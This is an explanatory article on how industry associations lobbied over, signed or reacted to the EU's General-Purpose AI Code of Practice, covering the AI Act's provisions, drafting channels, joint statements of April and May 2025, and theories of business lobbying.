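# How industry associations influence voluntary codes for general-purpose AI

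## What industry associations and voluntary AI codes are

An industry association, also called a trade association, is an organization of companies that represents its members' shared interests to governments and the public. CCIA Europe and the Business Software Alliance, for example, represent technology companies.

A voluntary code is a written set of commitments that companies may choose to sign. Governments use such codes when a law states a duty in broad terms and someone still has to work out what a company must do to meet it. The European Union (EU) did this for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, puts duties on the provider of such a model, meaning the company that develops it and places it on the EU market. The European Commission, the EU's executive,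 published the detail in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the GPAI Code) on 10 July 2025. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, calls the code key to the Act's implementation and reports "heated discussions" around it.

### Four roles for an association

An association can lobby over a code that others are writing by submitting comments, meeting officials and publishing open letters. It can sign the finished code in its own name, which commits the association itself, for example to publicising the code among its members, but commits a member company only if that company also signs. It can also write the code, and it can run the code by deciding who may join, checking on signatories, hearing complaints and removing those who break the rules.

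One association may hold several of these roles at once. Under EU data protection law, for example, an association can write a code for its sector and then run it. Ireland's Data Protection Commission calls such an association the "Code Owner" in *Codes of conduct*.

Associations can influence the GPAI Code only by lobbying the people who can change it. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission credits the text to independent experts and invites providers, not their associations, to sign. Signatories discuss how to apply the code in a Signatory Taskforce chaired by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that organised the drafting and enforces the Act's rules on these models. An association's larger members could take part as providers and later sign. Because no clause names an association, the final text doesn't show whether an association or a member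 company secured a change that industry wanted.

### Self-regulation and co-regulation

In self-regulation, an industry writes and enforces its own rules. A company that ignores them may face a reprimand or expulsion from the scheme, but it has broken no law. In co-regulation, a law sets the duties, and a code backed by a public authority fills in the detail.

EU policymakers long regarded codes as a poor substitute for law, according to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an article from early 2025. In 2016 they experimented with a code on illegal hate speech for the major online platforms. Their 2018 code on disinformation was criticized for lacking enforcement mechanisms, and a stronger version followed in 2022. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, then gave codes a formal role as co-regulation.

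The idea of including codes in the AI Act apparently came from France, Germany and Italy. In November 2023 their governments argued for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, an older name for much the same thing as GPAI models. Negotiators added codes of practice, which roughly fit that description, in the closing talks. Those talks left no public record. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) also gives a practical reason for the codes: the usual process for setting technical standards did not suit the Act's short timetable.

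The mandatory part is in two articles. Under Article 53, in the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 53*, every GPAI provider must:

- keep up-to-date technical documentation of the model, which the AI Office and national authorities can request;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its capabilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect rights holders' opt-outs;
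- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. Under *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must report serious incidents and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

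A provider that refuses to sign the GPAI Code still has all of these obligations, but it gives up a convenient way to prove that it complies. Both articles let providers rely on a code to show compliance until a harmonised standard (a formal European technical standard) exists. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

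Signing the GPAI Code does not give a company a presumption of conformity, which would mean that the regulator starts by assuming the company complies. Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act attach that presumption only to harmonised standards. EU lawmakers repeated the point when they amended the Act in July 2026, writing in recital 41 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Similarly, under the GPAI Code's own objectives, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". Gardhouse and colleagues, however, write that following the code does give a presumption of conformity, and *The AI Act's GPAI Code* took the same view a year earlier.

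Gardhouse and colleagues also discuss the GPAI Code under the heading of industry self-regulation. By the definitions above it is co-regulation, because the duties come from legislation and a public authority enforces them. But they are concerned about how much discretion providers have in deciding what those duties mean in practice, and classifying the Code as co-regulation does not address that concern.

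### Who draws up the GPAI Code and who judges it

Under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models have a different role from the rest of industry. The AI Office may invite all GPAI model providers, along with the relevant national authorities, "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code. Civil society organisations, industry, academia and other stakeholders, such as independent experts and downstream providers (which build on somebody else's model), "may support the process".

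The AI Act's article on codes of practice does not name industry associations. An association that develops no model of its own presumably counts as "industry", so it may only support the work, while the AI Office may invite its model-making members to help draw up the text. Recital 116, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, makes the same distinction in softer terms. It says that providers "could be invited to participate" and that the AI Office could "consult" civil society and other stakeholders where appropriate.

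Article 56 does not give anyone a right to take part. The AI Office had wide discretion and set up a process rather different from the one the article suggests. In its press release, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the Commission states that 13 independent experts developed the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. The Act gives such experts a supporting role, but they drafted the code. Providers commented on the drafts, as did associations and civil society groups, though providers also had their own workshops. Gardhouse and colleagues read Article 56 as giving providers the leading role, which is a fair reading of the law but does not establish who wrote the text or whose comments changed it.

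Once a code is finished, the Commission must assess whether it adequately covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, and publish its assessment. It must take "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The AI Office and the Board made the assessment together until 27 July 2026, when the amendments in the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect. The Commission and the Board have confirmed that the GPAI Code is adequate.

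The amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act, a binding decision that it adopts under the scrutiny of member-state representatives, and give the code "general validity within the Union". The Act did not define general validity, but on one reading in *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, it could have turned a voluntary code into an enforceable standard even for companies that had never signed. Article 53 still refers to an "approved" code. Recital 41 of the Omnibus addresses this by stating that providers should be able to rely on a code that has passed the adequacy assessment.

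Article 56 also allowed the Commission to set common rules for Articles 53 and 55 itself, again by implementing act, if a code could not be finished by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office found it inadequate. The Commission did not have to do so, but the possibility gave an association that wanted a weaker code a reason not to make it fail, since the Commission's rules would have applied to every provider. The strength of that reason depends on whether companies believed the Commission would act.

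### Codes that associations may write themselves

Other parts of EU law let industry draft the codes. Article 95 of the EU AI Act covers codes of conduct, which are separate from codes of practice. Through them, companies can voluntarily apply the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems to other systems, or make commitments on matters such as environmental sustainability and accessibility for people with disabilities. Individual providers, deployers (the organisations that use an AI system) or "organisations representing them" may draw up these codes. Civil society and academia may be involved, which roughly reverses the roles in Article 56. Because the commitments go beyond what the law requires for these systems, a company can drop out without breaching a legal duty. Although the AI Office and member states encourage codes of conduct, they are much closer to self-regulation than codes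 of practice are.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, lets associations write codes that carry binding duties. *Article 40* (2016) allows associations and other bodies that represent categories of companies to prepare codes that specify how the regulation applies to their sector. The association submits its draft to the national data protection authority, which approves the draft if it provides sufficient safeguards. If a code covers data processing in several member states, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, gives its opinion before approval. Every code must also contain a mechanism for mandatory monitoring of the companies that sign up.

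Under its guidance, Ireland's Data Protection Commission accepts draft codes only from representative bodies. An association must show that it represents its sector effectively, understands its members' needs and has consulted the relevant stakeholders. It must also name a monitoring body, internal or external, which the regulator has to accredit.

*The AI Act's GPAI Code* presents these GDPR codes as perhaps the closest precedent for the GPAI Code. The comparison holds up well for the use of a code to demonstrate compliance, but it is less helpful for judging influence. Associations are known to write the GDPR codes, so the open question is what the regulator made them change. Experts appointed by the Commission wrote the GPAI Code, so judging the associations' influence means finding out what they got those experts to change.

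### The chapters and dates of the GPAI Code

The GPAI Code consists of three chapters by separate groups of authors. The Transparency chapter covers the two documentation duties in Article 53 and comes with a Model Documentation Form for recording the required information. The Copyright chapter covers the copyright policy. Both are for all GPAI providers. (The public summary of training content has its own template from the AI Office.)

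The Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, a signatory must look for systemic risks that its model's capabilities could create, and must always examine four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. It then tests the model, including as part of larger systems with access to tools. It also models how harm could occur and estimates how severe it would be. Independent external evaluators take part in this process. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

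The AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024. Drafts of the code followed on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, after the Act's deadline of 2 May. A week later the Commission published its invitation to sign, *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), and on 2 August 2025 the duties in Articles 53 and 55 began to apply. The Signatory Taskforce has been working since January 2026. The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 for new models and begin on 2 August 2027 for those already on the market when the duties started. The text may change again, since the Commission promises in its *General FAQ* to review it at least every two years.

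### Stringency, enforceability, uptake and compliance

People who argue over whether an association weakened a code often mean different things by "weak".

Stringency is how much a code demands beyond what companies already do. A clause that calls for outside evaluators would be a big change for a developer that has only tested its models in-house, but no change for one that already uses outside evaluators. A code's length or tone is therefore a poor guide to its stringency, particularly in this industry. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* notes that many leading AI companies already exceed the regulatory minimum, some with voluntary external audits.

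Enforceability concerns who, if anyone, can detect, establish and penalise a breach. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the GPAI Code often leaves providers to choose the measures they consider "appropriate" or in line with the "state of the art", and to justify the choice. A regulator can easily establish that a report is missing, but it is much harder to establish that a safeguard was not appropriate when the company knows the model far better than the regulator does.

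Uptake refers to which of a code's intended companies sign it. For example, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the GPAI Code, and Meta refused. Compliance refers to whether signatories then do what they promised. A signatory that fills in the Model Documentation Form at launch and then lets it go out of date counts towards uptake but is not complying.

These outcomes can move in opposite directions. A strict code may lose signatories, and *The AI Act's GPAI Code* warned that if major developers stayed out, companies that had committed to higher standards would face closer scrutiny than companies that had committed to nothing. If an association gets a demanding clause removed and two more large developers then sign, stringency falls while uptake rises. Critics can fairly accuse the association of gutting the code, even if it can fairly claim to have helped save it.

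Vague wording similarly makes a code easy to sign and compliance easy to claim, but it also makes the code harder to enforce. Companies can even comply perfectly because the code requires so little. Stricter enforcement does not always help. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* also raises the concern that companies may stop offering commitments beyond the legal minimum if regulators enforce them as strictly as the legal duties. Companies that don't sign a code are not necessarily breaking the law. Meta can still meet Articles 53 and 55 by other means if it satisfies the Commission that they are adequate.

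## Finding out whom an association speaks for and what it wants

CCIA, the US association whose Brussels office is CCIA Europe, describes itself as "a unified voice for the digital sector". To test such a claim, a reader needs to know which companies belong to the association, who pays for it and how its members settle on a position. Member lists are usually easy to find, but voting rules often are not.

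### Membership, money and votes

The association's own website is the place to start. CCIA's, for example, links to a full list of its members. That list shows the current members, who may differ from those the association had when it commented on the GPAI Code in 2025. CCIA Europe (2026) announced in March that Airbnb had joined its activities in the EU, eight months after the Code was published, so Airbnb was not among the members behind the association's comments on the drafts. An archived copy of the list from the month of the comment shows who the members were at the time.

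Some companies also publish lists of the trade associations they belong to. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, lists CCIA and the European and Asia-Pacific arm of the Business Software Alliance (BSA), among others. Comparing a few such pages shows that some companies belong to several associations.

The number of companies an association says it represents can mislead. According to AALEP's 2021 profile *Biggest Tech Associations Representing Digital Companies*, DigitalEurope had 61 companies and 37 national trade associations as members and represented more than 10,000 companies. Nearly all of those companies presumably belonged only to a national association, and many may never have seen the position papers DigitalEurope wrote on their behalf.

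The next place to look is the EU Transparency Register, a public database of organisations that try to influence EU policy. An entry should show which interests an organisation represents, on whose behalf and with what resources, including donations and sponsorship. Associations often print their register number on their papers, which makes the right entry easy to find. DigitalEurope's *Creating an effective framework for combating child sexual abuse and exploitation online* (2022), for example, has it on the first page. Registration is voluntary, but under the register's guidelines, European Commissioners and their private offices may meet only registered organisations.

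Associations fill in their own register entries. The register's staff can investigate registrants and apply measures against them, according to slides from the Secretariat of the Transparency Register (2025), and anyone can complain, but the figures still need checking. In 2021, LobbyFacts' *Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA)*, a page on a website that republishes register data, carried a warning that CCIA's lobbying costs looked improbable for an organisation with lobbyists accredited to the European Parliament.

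An association's lobbying spending also does not show who funds it. US trade associations file a public tax return, Form 990, which gives their income from dues but need not reveal what each member paid. Individual payments matter because business associations tend to base a company's votes on its dues, and its dues on its turnover or workforce, according to *Interest group organization* (Streeck and Hassel, 2002). Equal voting is found mainly in associations that companies must join, such as Austria's business chamber.

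If a Brussels technology association follows this pattern, its largest members can outvote the rest, but it may not follow it. CCIA's description of itself mentions neither fees nor votes. Many Brussels associations are Belgian non-profits, whose statutes are published in Belgium's official gazette and can be checked there. Formal votes may also be rare. If staff circulate a draft and wait for objections, the companies with policy teams in Brussels will have the most say.

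### The two pressures on an association

Schmitter and Streeck argue in *The organization of business interests* that two pressures shape how associations organise themselves. The "logic of membership" comes from the member companies, which want the association to represent their views faithfully. The "logic of influence" comes from governments and other groups the association deals with, which want a partner that offers useful information, compromises and can get its members to accept what it agrees to.

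Streeck and Hassel explain that an association can satisfy its members most easily if it is small and they are all alike. Officials, however, prefer a broad association, because its demands are more negotiable and they can deal with one organisation instead of ten. A broad association has to combine many special interests into one position, which looks diluted to almost every member.

Suppose an association includes companies that train AI models and companies that build products on them. The GPAI Code's documentation measures burden the model makers but give the other companies useful information. The association can ask for simpler rules or more time without upsetting any members, but it can't easily ask for less documentation. Its position paper will then leave out a point that matters a great deal to some of them. The paper is acceptable to every member, but an outsider can learn rather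 little from it about what any one company wants.

This kind of dilution is likely when members disagree, care about the issue and could credibly threaten to leave. It is much less likely when the issue affects only a few of them. Most companies in a general technology association will never train a model with systemic risk, so they have little reason to spend time on the Safety and Security chapter. The few that do train such models can in effect set the association's position on the chapter, even if every member has one vote. Weighting votes by dues would give them even more influence.

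A general appeal for clarity therefore suggests a compromise, while a detailed objection to one clause suggests that it affects someone in particular. This is only a rule of thumb, because staff can write detailed objections on their own initiative and have their own interests. According to Streeck and Hassel, professional staff want a stable income for the association and lasting relations with officials, and a well-established association can risk disappointing its members now and then to keep its access.

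Streeck and Hassel note that multinationals can usually lobby for themselves and have little wish to see their interests diluted. A demand missing from an association's paper may still appear in a large member's own submission.

Associations had less to bargain with over the GPAI Code than they do over some other codes. Officials value an association partly because it can secure its members' agreement. CCIA Europe could tell the AI Office what might put companies off signing, but it could not promise that any provider would sign.

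### The associations around the GPAI Code

Five of the associations are the usual representatives of large technology companies in Brussels. CCIA Europe represents a broad range of internet and communications companies, BSA represents makers of business software, and DOT Europe represents online platforms. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), based in Washington, has members from across the technology industry. DigitalEurope has both companies and national associations as members.

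The associations' memberships overlap. AALEP's profile lists Amazon, Facebook (now Meta), Google and Microsoft as members of EDiMA (now DOT Europe), and the same companies appear in AALEP's lists for CCIA and DigitalEurope. The lists date from 2021, but they show why the five associations should not be counted as separate constituencies.

National technology associations, such as Germany's Bitkom and NLdigital in the Netherlands, form another group, together with start-up bodies such as Allied for Startups. They sound more local than CCIA Europe, and many of their members are more local. But an American company's national subsidiary can often join a national association, so a letter signed by a German or Dutch association may not represent purely German or Dutch interests.

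The interests of smaller model developers are harder to infer from the associations they join. A European company that trains its own models may belong to a start-up association whose other members mostly buy access to other companies' models. Its interests differ from theirs and also from Google's. The Safety and Security chapter may not apply to it, but it has fewer lawyers to deal with the other two chapters.

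Downstream companies benefit when a provider has to document its model, but they worry about taking on a provider's duties themselves if they modify the model. General business confederations, such as those of Sweden and Denmark, include many such companies.

Rightsholders took the other side on copyright. Associations of publishers, authors and music companies wanted AI developers to face stricter rules on opt-outs and on the use of protected works for training. A federation of publishers is as much an industry association as CCIA Europe, so industry was divided over how strict the Code should be on copyright.

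### Who signed the joint statements of April and May 2025

Two joint statements from the last months of drafting show how to put this to use. Both asked for a simpler and less burdensome Code. Allied for Startups published one in April 2025, Allied for Startups' *Industry Joint Statement on the Code of Practice on General-Purpose AI*, and a different group of associations signed EuroISPA's *Putting Simplification into Action* in May. (EuroISPA is the European association of internet service providers.)

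| Statement signed | Associations |
|---|---|
| April only (13) | Adigital and AMETIC (Spain); AI Chamber CEE (Central and Eastern Europe); Bitkom (Germany); Confederation of Industry (Czech Republic); Danish Entrepreneurs; Digital Poland Association; ITL (Estonia); NLdigital (Netherlands); SAPIE (Slovakia); Startup Hungary; Technology Industries of Finland; Technology Ireland |
| May only (8) | BSA; CCIA Europe; Confederation of Danish Industry; Confederation of Swedish Enterprise; DOT Europe; EuroISPA; ITI; Union of Entrepreneurs and Employers (Poland) |
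| Both (2) | Allied for Startups; Anitec-Assinform (Italy) |

Allied for Startups introduces the April statement as its own "alongside 12 leading industry organisations", which would make 13 signatories, but the list has 15 names. Two organisations may have joined after the introduction was written, though nothing on the page confirms this. The names are better evidence than the stated total, so 15 is the more reliable count.

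Ten associations signed the May statement, including two that had signed the April one, so 23 different associations signed at least one of them. Most of the April signatories were national or start-up associations. The May signatories included general business confederations and four of the five large technology associations described above, all except DigitalEurope. Someone who saw only one of the statements could reasonably have taken the April one for a plea from Europe's smaller technology companies, or the May one for a plea from the large American firms and their allies.

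The associations were, to some extent, a broad front. The May signatories say that they represent companies "of all sizes", from model developers to those that deploy AI systems. That may well describe their combined membership accurately, but it does not show how many of those companies asked for the statement or read it.

The ten signatures on the May statement do not represent ten independent opinions, because the associations' memberships overlap. Cloudflare belongs to both CCIA and BSA, so at least two of the signatures represent it if it held both memberships at the time. Among GPAI providers, Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft may also have been represented more than once, since they appeared often in the 2021 member lists, but those lists are four years older than the statement. Establishing which providers belonged to several of the signatories would require checking each association's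 member list from May 2025.

The overlap between signatories can also be smaller or larger than the overlap between their members. For example, Poland appears on both lists through different organisations, a digital industry association in April and an employers' union in May, which might share many members or hardly any.

### How BSA and CCIA Europe reacted to the final Code

BSA and CCIA Europe both signed the May statement, but they publicly disagreed about the final Code on 10 July 2025, the day the Commission published it.

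In *BSA Reaction to EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the Business Software Alliance (BSA) said the text contained "welcome improvements" that made it more flexible and workable. BSA singled out better protection for trade secrets, a closer fit with the scope of the AI Act and a reference to the EU copyright exception for text and data mining, which lets companies copy works for automated analysis unless the rightsholder opts out. It said the drafters had partly addressed some of its concerns, but other provisions still troubled it.

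CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025) was much more negative. The association acknowledged that the safety measures had become clearer but called them "overly prescriptive", citing external evaluations as an example. It said that important measures still went beyond the Act and that the copyright section "has worsened". In that section, it objected to complaint-handling mechanisms, specific requirements for search engines and vague plans for new opt-out methods.

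Membership probably explains part of the difference between CCIA Europe's and BSA's responses to the same document. Requirements for search engines matter a great deal to a company that runs one but hardly at all to most makers of business software. CCIA Europe's objection to these requirements is detailed enough to suggest a particular member's interest, although the association did not name one. Protection of trade secrets, which BSA welcomed, is an obvious concern for companies that sell software to other businesses.

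The reactions also had more than one audience. BSA described its suggestions and the concerns that the drafters had addressed, telling its members that their dues had achieved something and officials that it was a reasonable partner. By criticising the Code, CCIA Europe kept up the pressure for further changes and assured its members that it had not given in. Neither statement is a neutral assessment of the Code. BSA even wrote that the Code would soon become "binding", although only the Act's own duties were about to take effect.

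Both associations did want more time for companies, a natural point of agreement because no member loses anything from a delay. The May statement had also included a request for enough time to comply.

### The Frontier Model Forum and Partnership on AI

Some of the same companies also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, founded in 2023, which develops safety practices for the most advanced models and helps companies, governments and researchers share information about risks. Its member companies fund it through fees, and their representatives make up its operating board. It is a 501(c)(6) business league, the US tax category that covers trade associations, but it says it does not lobby.

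In August 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's home page, *Advancing frontier AI safety and security*, named Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. These four can be treated as confirmed members, but the Forum may have others. They are far more alike than the members of CCIA or DigitalEurope, so they should find it easier to agree on technical detail. The Forum's work includes identifying best practices and supporting standards, so it could affect what counts as "state of the art" under the GPAI Code even without lobbying.

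Partnership on AI is not an industry association in the sense used here, because it brings companies together with civil society groups and academics. In *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, it reports that it took part in the plenary sessions and all four working groups for the Code, and submitted written comments on several drafts. It also reports that the final text reflects most of its recommendations. This is a self-assessment and deserves caution, as does BSA's more modest one.

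Partnership on AI took nearly the opposite view to CCIA Europe on external evaluations. It welcomed them and wanted the next version of the Code to contain more detailed guidance, including legal protection for evaluators. It also wanted more guidance on what companies should disclose to the public. A company can belong to both kinds of organisation, so its memberships alone don't show what it thinks about external evaluations.

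### What position papers reveal

Associations rarely publish the internal discussion behind a position, so outsiders depend on what associations write for officials. Participants in the Commission's early consultation on AI regulation, which opened in February 2020, could answer survey questions and also submit a text, so outsiders can compare the texts with the survey answers.

Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, analysed the survey answers of 505 organisations located in the EU. On a scale from 1 to 5, business scored 3.92 for concern about AI's risks, against 4.39 for academic institutions and 4.60 for non-governmental organisations. Business was also less keen on strict rules, at 4.18 against 4.54 and 4.72. These gaps were wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. Still, 4.18 out of 5 is a good deal of support for mandatory requirements.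 Business in 2020 wanted lighter regulation, on average, and not an absence of regulation. (The study groups individual companies with associations, so it can't show whether associations were more or less cautious than their members.)

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, compared answers like these with the submitted texts. They collected 857 submissions from three rounds that ran until April 2021 and found matching survey answers for 348. A large language model then scored each text from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, concern about rights, and emphasis on explainability (whether people can understand an AI system's decisions).

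The model's scores were extremely consistent over five runs but bore little relation to the same organisations' survey answers. The correlation was 0.03 for safety, 0.18 for rights and 0.10 for explainability, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. A revised prompt that asked the model to predict the survey answers did hardly any better.

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina then put both measures on a common scale and subtracted the survey score from the text score. Business associations had the largest positive gap, at +1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.33), meaning they voiced more concern about AI in their texts than their survey answers would suggest. Public authorities had a negative gap, at −0.70. The sample included only 38 business associations and 15 public authorities.

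The study does not show that associations exaggerate their worries to please officials, and Batzdorfer and Santagiustina explicitly decline to infer strategic intent. The survey measured how concerned an organisation said it was, while the model mainly measured whether a text discussed the risks. An association that discussed safety at length to argue that existing law already deals with it might still get a high score. The gap is also relative to other participants. Business reported less concern than others in the survey, so even an average amount of risk language in its texts would produce a positive gap.

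The finding is still a good reason not to judge what an association wants by its tone. The consultation took place years before anyone drafted the GPAI Code, but the habits of writing for officials probably haven't changed much. DigitalEurope, for instance, opened its 2022 paper on child sexual abuse by saying that it "fully supports" the Commission's goal. A sentence like that is easy to write and commits no member to anything. The changes to the text that an association requests are better evidence of its aims, especially when some of its members would have to live with a result that others prefer.

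## Tracing how associations reached the drafters

An association that wanted to change the GPAI Code had to get its request to the 13 independent experts writing it. The AI Office had appointed them as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. Some ways of reaching them were open to any association that qualified, while others were open only to the companies that make the models.

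### Who could take part

The European AI Office's *Call for expression of interest* (2024) lists associations among the "other industry organisations" that could join the Plenary, the assembly of all participants. To qualify, an association had to be in the Transparency Register and have existing or planned operations in the EU. It also had to show, from its statutes, mission statement or track record, that the code would affect its members or its own work.

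A technology association did not have to show that it was representative. Civil society groups and rightsholders' organisations did, and they also needed an actual presence in the EU. A federation of publishers therefore had to document whom it represented, while a technology association based in Washington could in principle qualify with some European partnerships and a mission statement.

The call also encouraged individual rightsholders to work through a body that represented them. A technology company that built products on someone else's model could join in its own name, and so could every association it belonged to.

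| Channel | Could an association use it? | What participants could do | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public consultation, July to September 2024 | Yes | Answer set questions and attach papers | 427 submissions; results in summary |
| Surveys on the drafts | Yes, once in the Plenary | Comment in writing | 354 submissions on the first draft, 336 on the second |
| Working groups and plenaries | Yes, once in the Plenary | Put questions, answer polls, sometimes speak | Summaries for the Plenary |
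| Provider workshops | No | Talk directly with the chairs | High-level minutes, promised to the Plenary |
| One-to-one meetings with a chair | Yes, on request | Discuss a draft | No common log; one chair published his own |
| Meetings with member states | No, but it could lobby the ministries | Hear from the chairs and respond | Dates and bodies |

### Written comments and open meetings

The consultation closed on 18 September 2024, before there was a draft, and the answers became the basis for the first one. It was a good opportunity to influence what the code would cover, although the AI Office had chosen the questions. COMMUNIA (2024), a group that campaigns for the public domain, has put the consultation form online. On the form, the AI Office warned contributors that it might publish their answers and said that it would base its summary on aggregated data. Aggregated data does not show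 what a particular association asked for, so outsiders mostly depend on associations that publish their own submissions.

Only Plenary participants could answer the surveys on the drafts. The first draft came out on 14 November 2024, and the survey form, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), set a deadline of noon on 28 November. Participants had nearly four weeks for the second draft, but those weeks included Christmas. They had 19 days for the third, until 30 March 2025, according to the chairs' opening statement in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

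Two weeks is very little time for an association to send a long technical draft to its members, collect their objections and agree on a reply, so a late or vague submission may reflect the short deadline more than a lack of interest.

The published counts also don't separate associations from other participants. The European Commission reports a final total of over 1,600 written submissions and over 1,400 participants, but neither figure shows how many organisations commented or how often each did.

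The working groups met online after each draft. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) describes participants giving verbal feedback, asking the chairs questions and answering polls at the meetings held in the week of 18 November, days after the first draft appeared. Nearly 1,000 people had attended the opening plenary on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), so few of them could expect to speak. The European AI Office counted 18 working group meetings and plenaries for all categories of participant over the whole process.

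### Provider workshops and private meetings

Model providers could do all of this and also attend their own workshops. The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft. The European Commission explained in *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) that the chairs would lead the discussion with guiding questions, based for instance on providers' consultation responses. Providers could therefore explain and defend their submissions in person. The timetable in the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* shows a fourth round of workshops by late March 2025.

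The discussions followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. The AI Office promised high-level minutes to all Plenary participants. Even if complete, these minutes would not show whether a provider was making its own argument or one that members of its association had agreed on.

Associations were not included in the provider workshops, but they could ask a chair for a meeting. The only public record of such meetings comes from Alexander Peukert, the law professor who co-chaired the work on copyright. Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* has 34 entries, including lectures and conferences. Nine are meetings with named AI or software companies: two with OpenAI and one each with Adobe, Alibaba, Amazon, Hugging Face, Meta, Microsoft and Midjourney. Two are with technology associations, AI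 Chamber and Bitkom, and two are with associations of music and academic publishers.

Both technology associations met Peukert about the third draft, whereas six of the companies had already discussed the second draft with him. The list of his meetings names none of the five large Brussels technology associations, though two entries give no name. It covers only one of the 13 experts and does not show who was refused a meeting or who never asked for one. CCIA Europe may have left copyright meetings to its members, several of which could get them on their own.

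The chairs also presented the first draft to member states' experts from the AI Board on 27 November 2024, to the Board itself on 10 December and to a European Parliament working group the next day. No association took part in its own right, but any association could try to persuade a national ministry beforehand.

Access narrowed further after the last survey closed. In late June 2025 Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission was planning a workshop to discuss the final code and persuade companies to sign it. Peukert's list includes discussions of the "final version" with the German, Italian and Finnish governments on 25 and 27 June, about two weeks before publication. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Their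 opinion article gives no dates or names for the meetings, but Nemitz had been a director at the Commission until earlier that year. A member company could have passed the late text to its association, but no public evidence shows that this happened.

### What an association could offer the drafters

Bouwen (2002), in *A Comparative Study of Business Lobbying in the European Parliament*, explains access as an exchange. Officials need information that they don't have, and they open their doors to whoever can supply it. Bouwen calls this information "access goods" and describes three kinds, with examples from banking:

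- expert knowledge, such as a bank's explanation of how capital rules work in practice;
- the combined interests of a sector across Europe, which the European Banking Federation can report;
- the combined interests of a sector in one country, which the Belgian Bankers Association can report.

Bouwen argues that the Commission needs expert knowledge most, because it drafts technical legislation with too few staff. Large companies have the most expertise and can provide it faster, because their managers can decide on an answer while an association is still consulting its members. Bouwen therefore predicted that individual companies would have the best access to the Commission, followed by European associations and then national ones. He expected national associations to do best with the Council, where governments want to know how a proposal would affect their own industry.

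To test this, Bouwen interviewed 22 Commission financial services officials in May 2001 and asked them to rank their contacts by usefulness and regularity. Fifteen put European associations first, and only six put individual companies first. Bouwen then converted the full rankings into a scale on which consultants scored 0, European associations 2.16, companies 1.80 and national associations 1.12. The prediction about the Commission was wrong, but not by much. In the Council, as predicted, national associations (1.91) scored far higher than European ones (0.10).

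The drafting of the GPAI Code seems to fit Bouwen's prediction better than his result. The chairs needed to know how companies train, test and secure their models. Much of that is not public, and the people who know it are the companies' engineers, not policy staff at CCIA Europe. There were also so few main model providers that the chairs could put them all in one online meeting, whereas officials who want the view of Europe's banks need someone to collect it. An association's summary of the providers' views was therefore of little use to the chairs.

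Associations could contribute more on the companies that build on the models. There are thousands of these companies, and most will never send anyone to a working group. DigitalEurope or a national body such as Bitkom could find out what documentation they need from providers and which draft measures would cause them trouble. No single AI company could do this credibly, because it is their supplier. This advantage applies most to the Transparency chapter and hardly at all to the Safety and Security chapter.

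An association can also raise an objection that several members share but none wants to make under its own name. This helps the members but makes the objection less useful to drafters, who can't ask the companies behind it follow-up questions.

Bouwen's figures come from banking regulation about 25 years ago, and the chairs of the GPAI Code were unpaid outside experts, not officials. Bouwen also measured contacts, and warns that access does not necessarily mean influence.

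### The investigation of April 2025

On 30 April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, published *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation into the process. They interviewed insiders and analysed lobby papers, including confidential ones that companies had sent to member states. The insiders they quote come mostly from civil society and writers' organisations. Several are anonymous, and none speaks for a model provider or a technology association. The investigation is good evidence of how the process looked to participants outside the provider workshops, but weaker evidence of what happened inside them.

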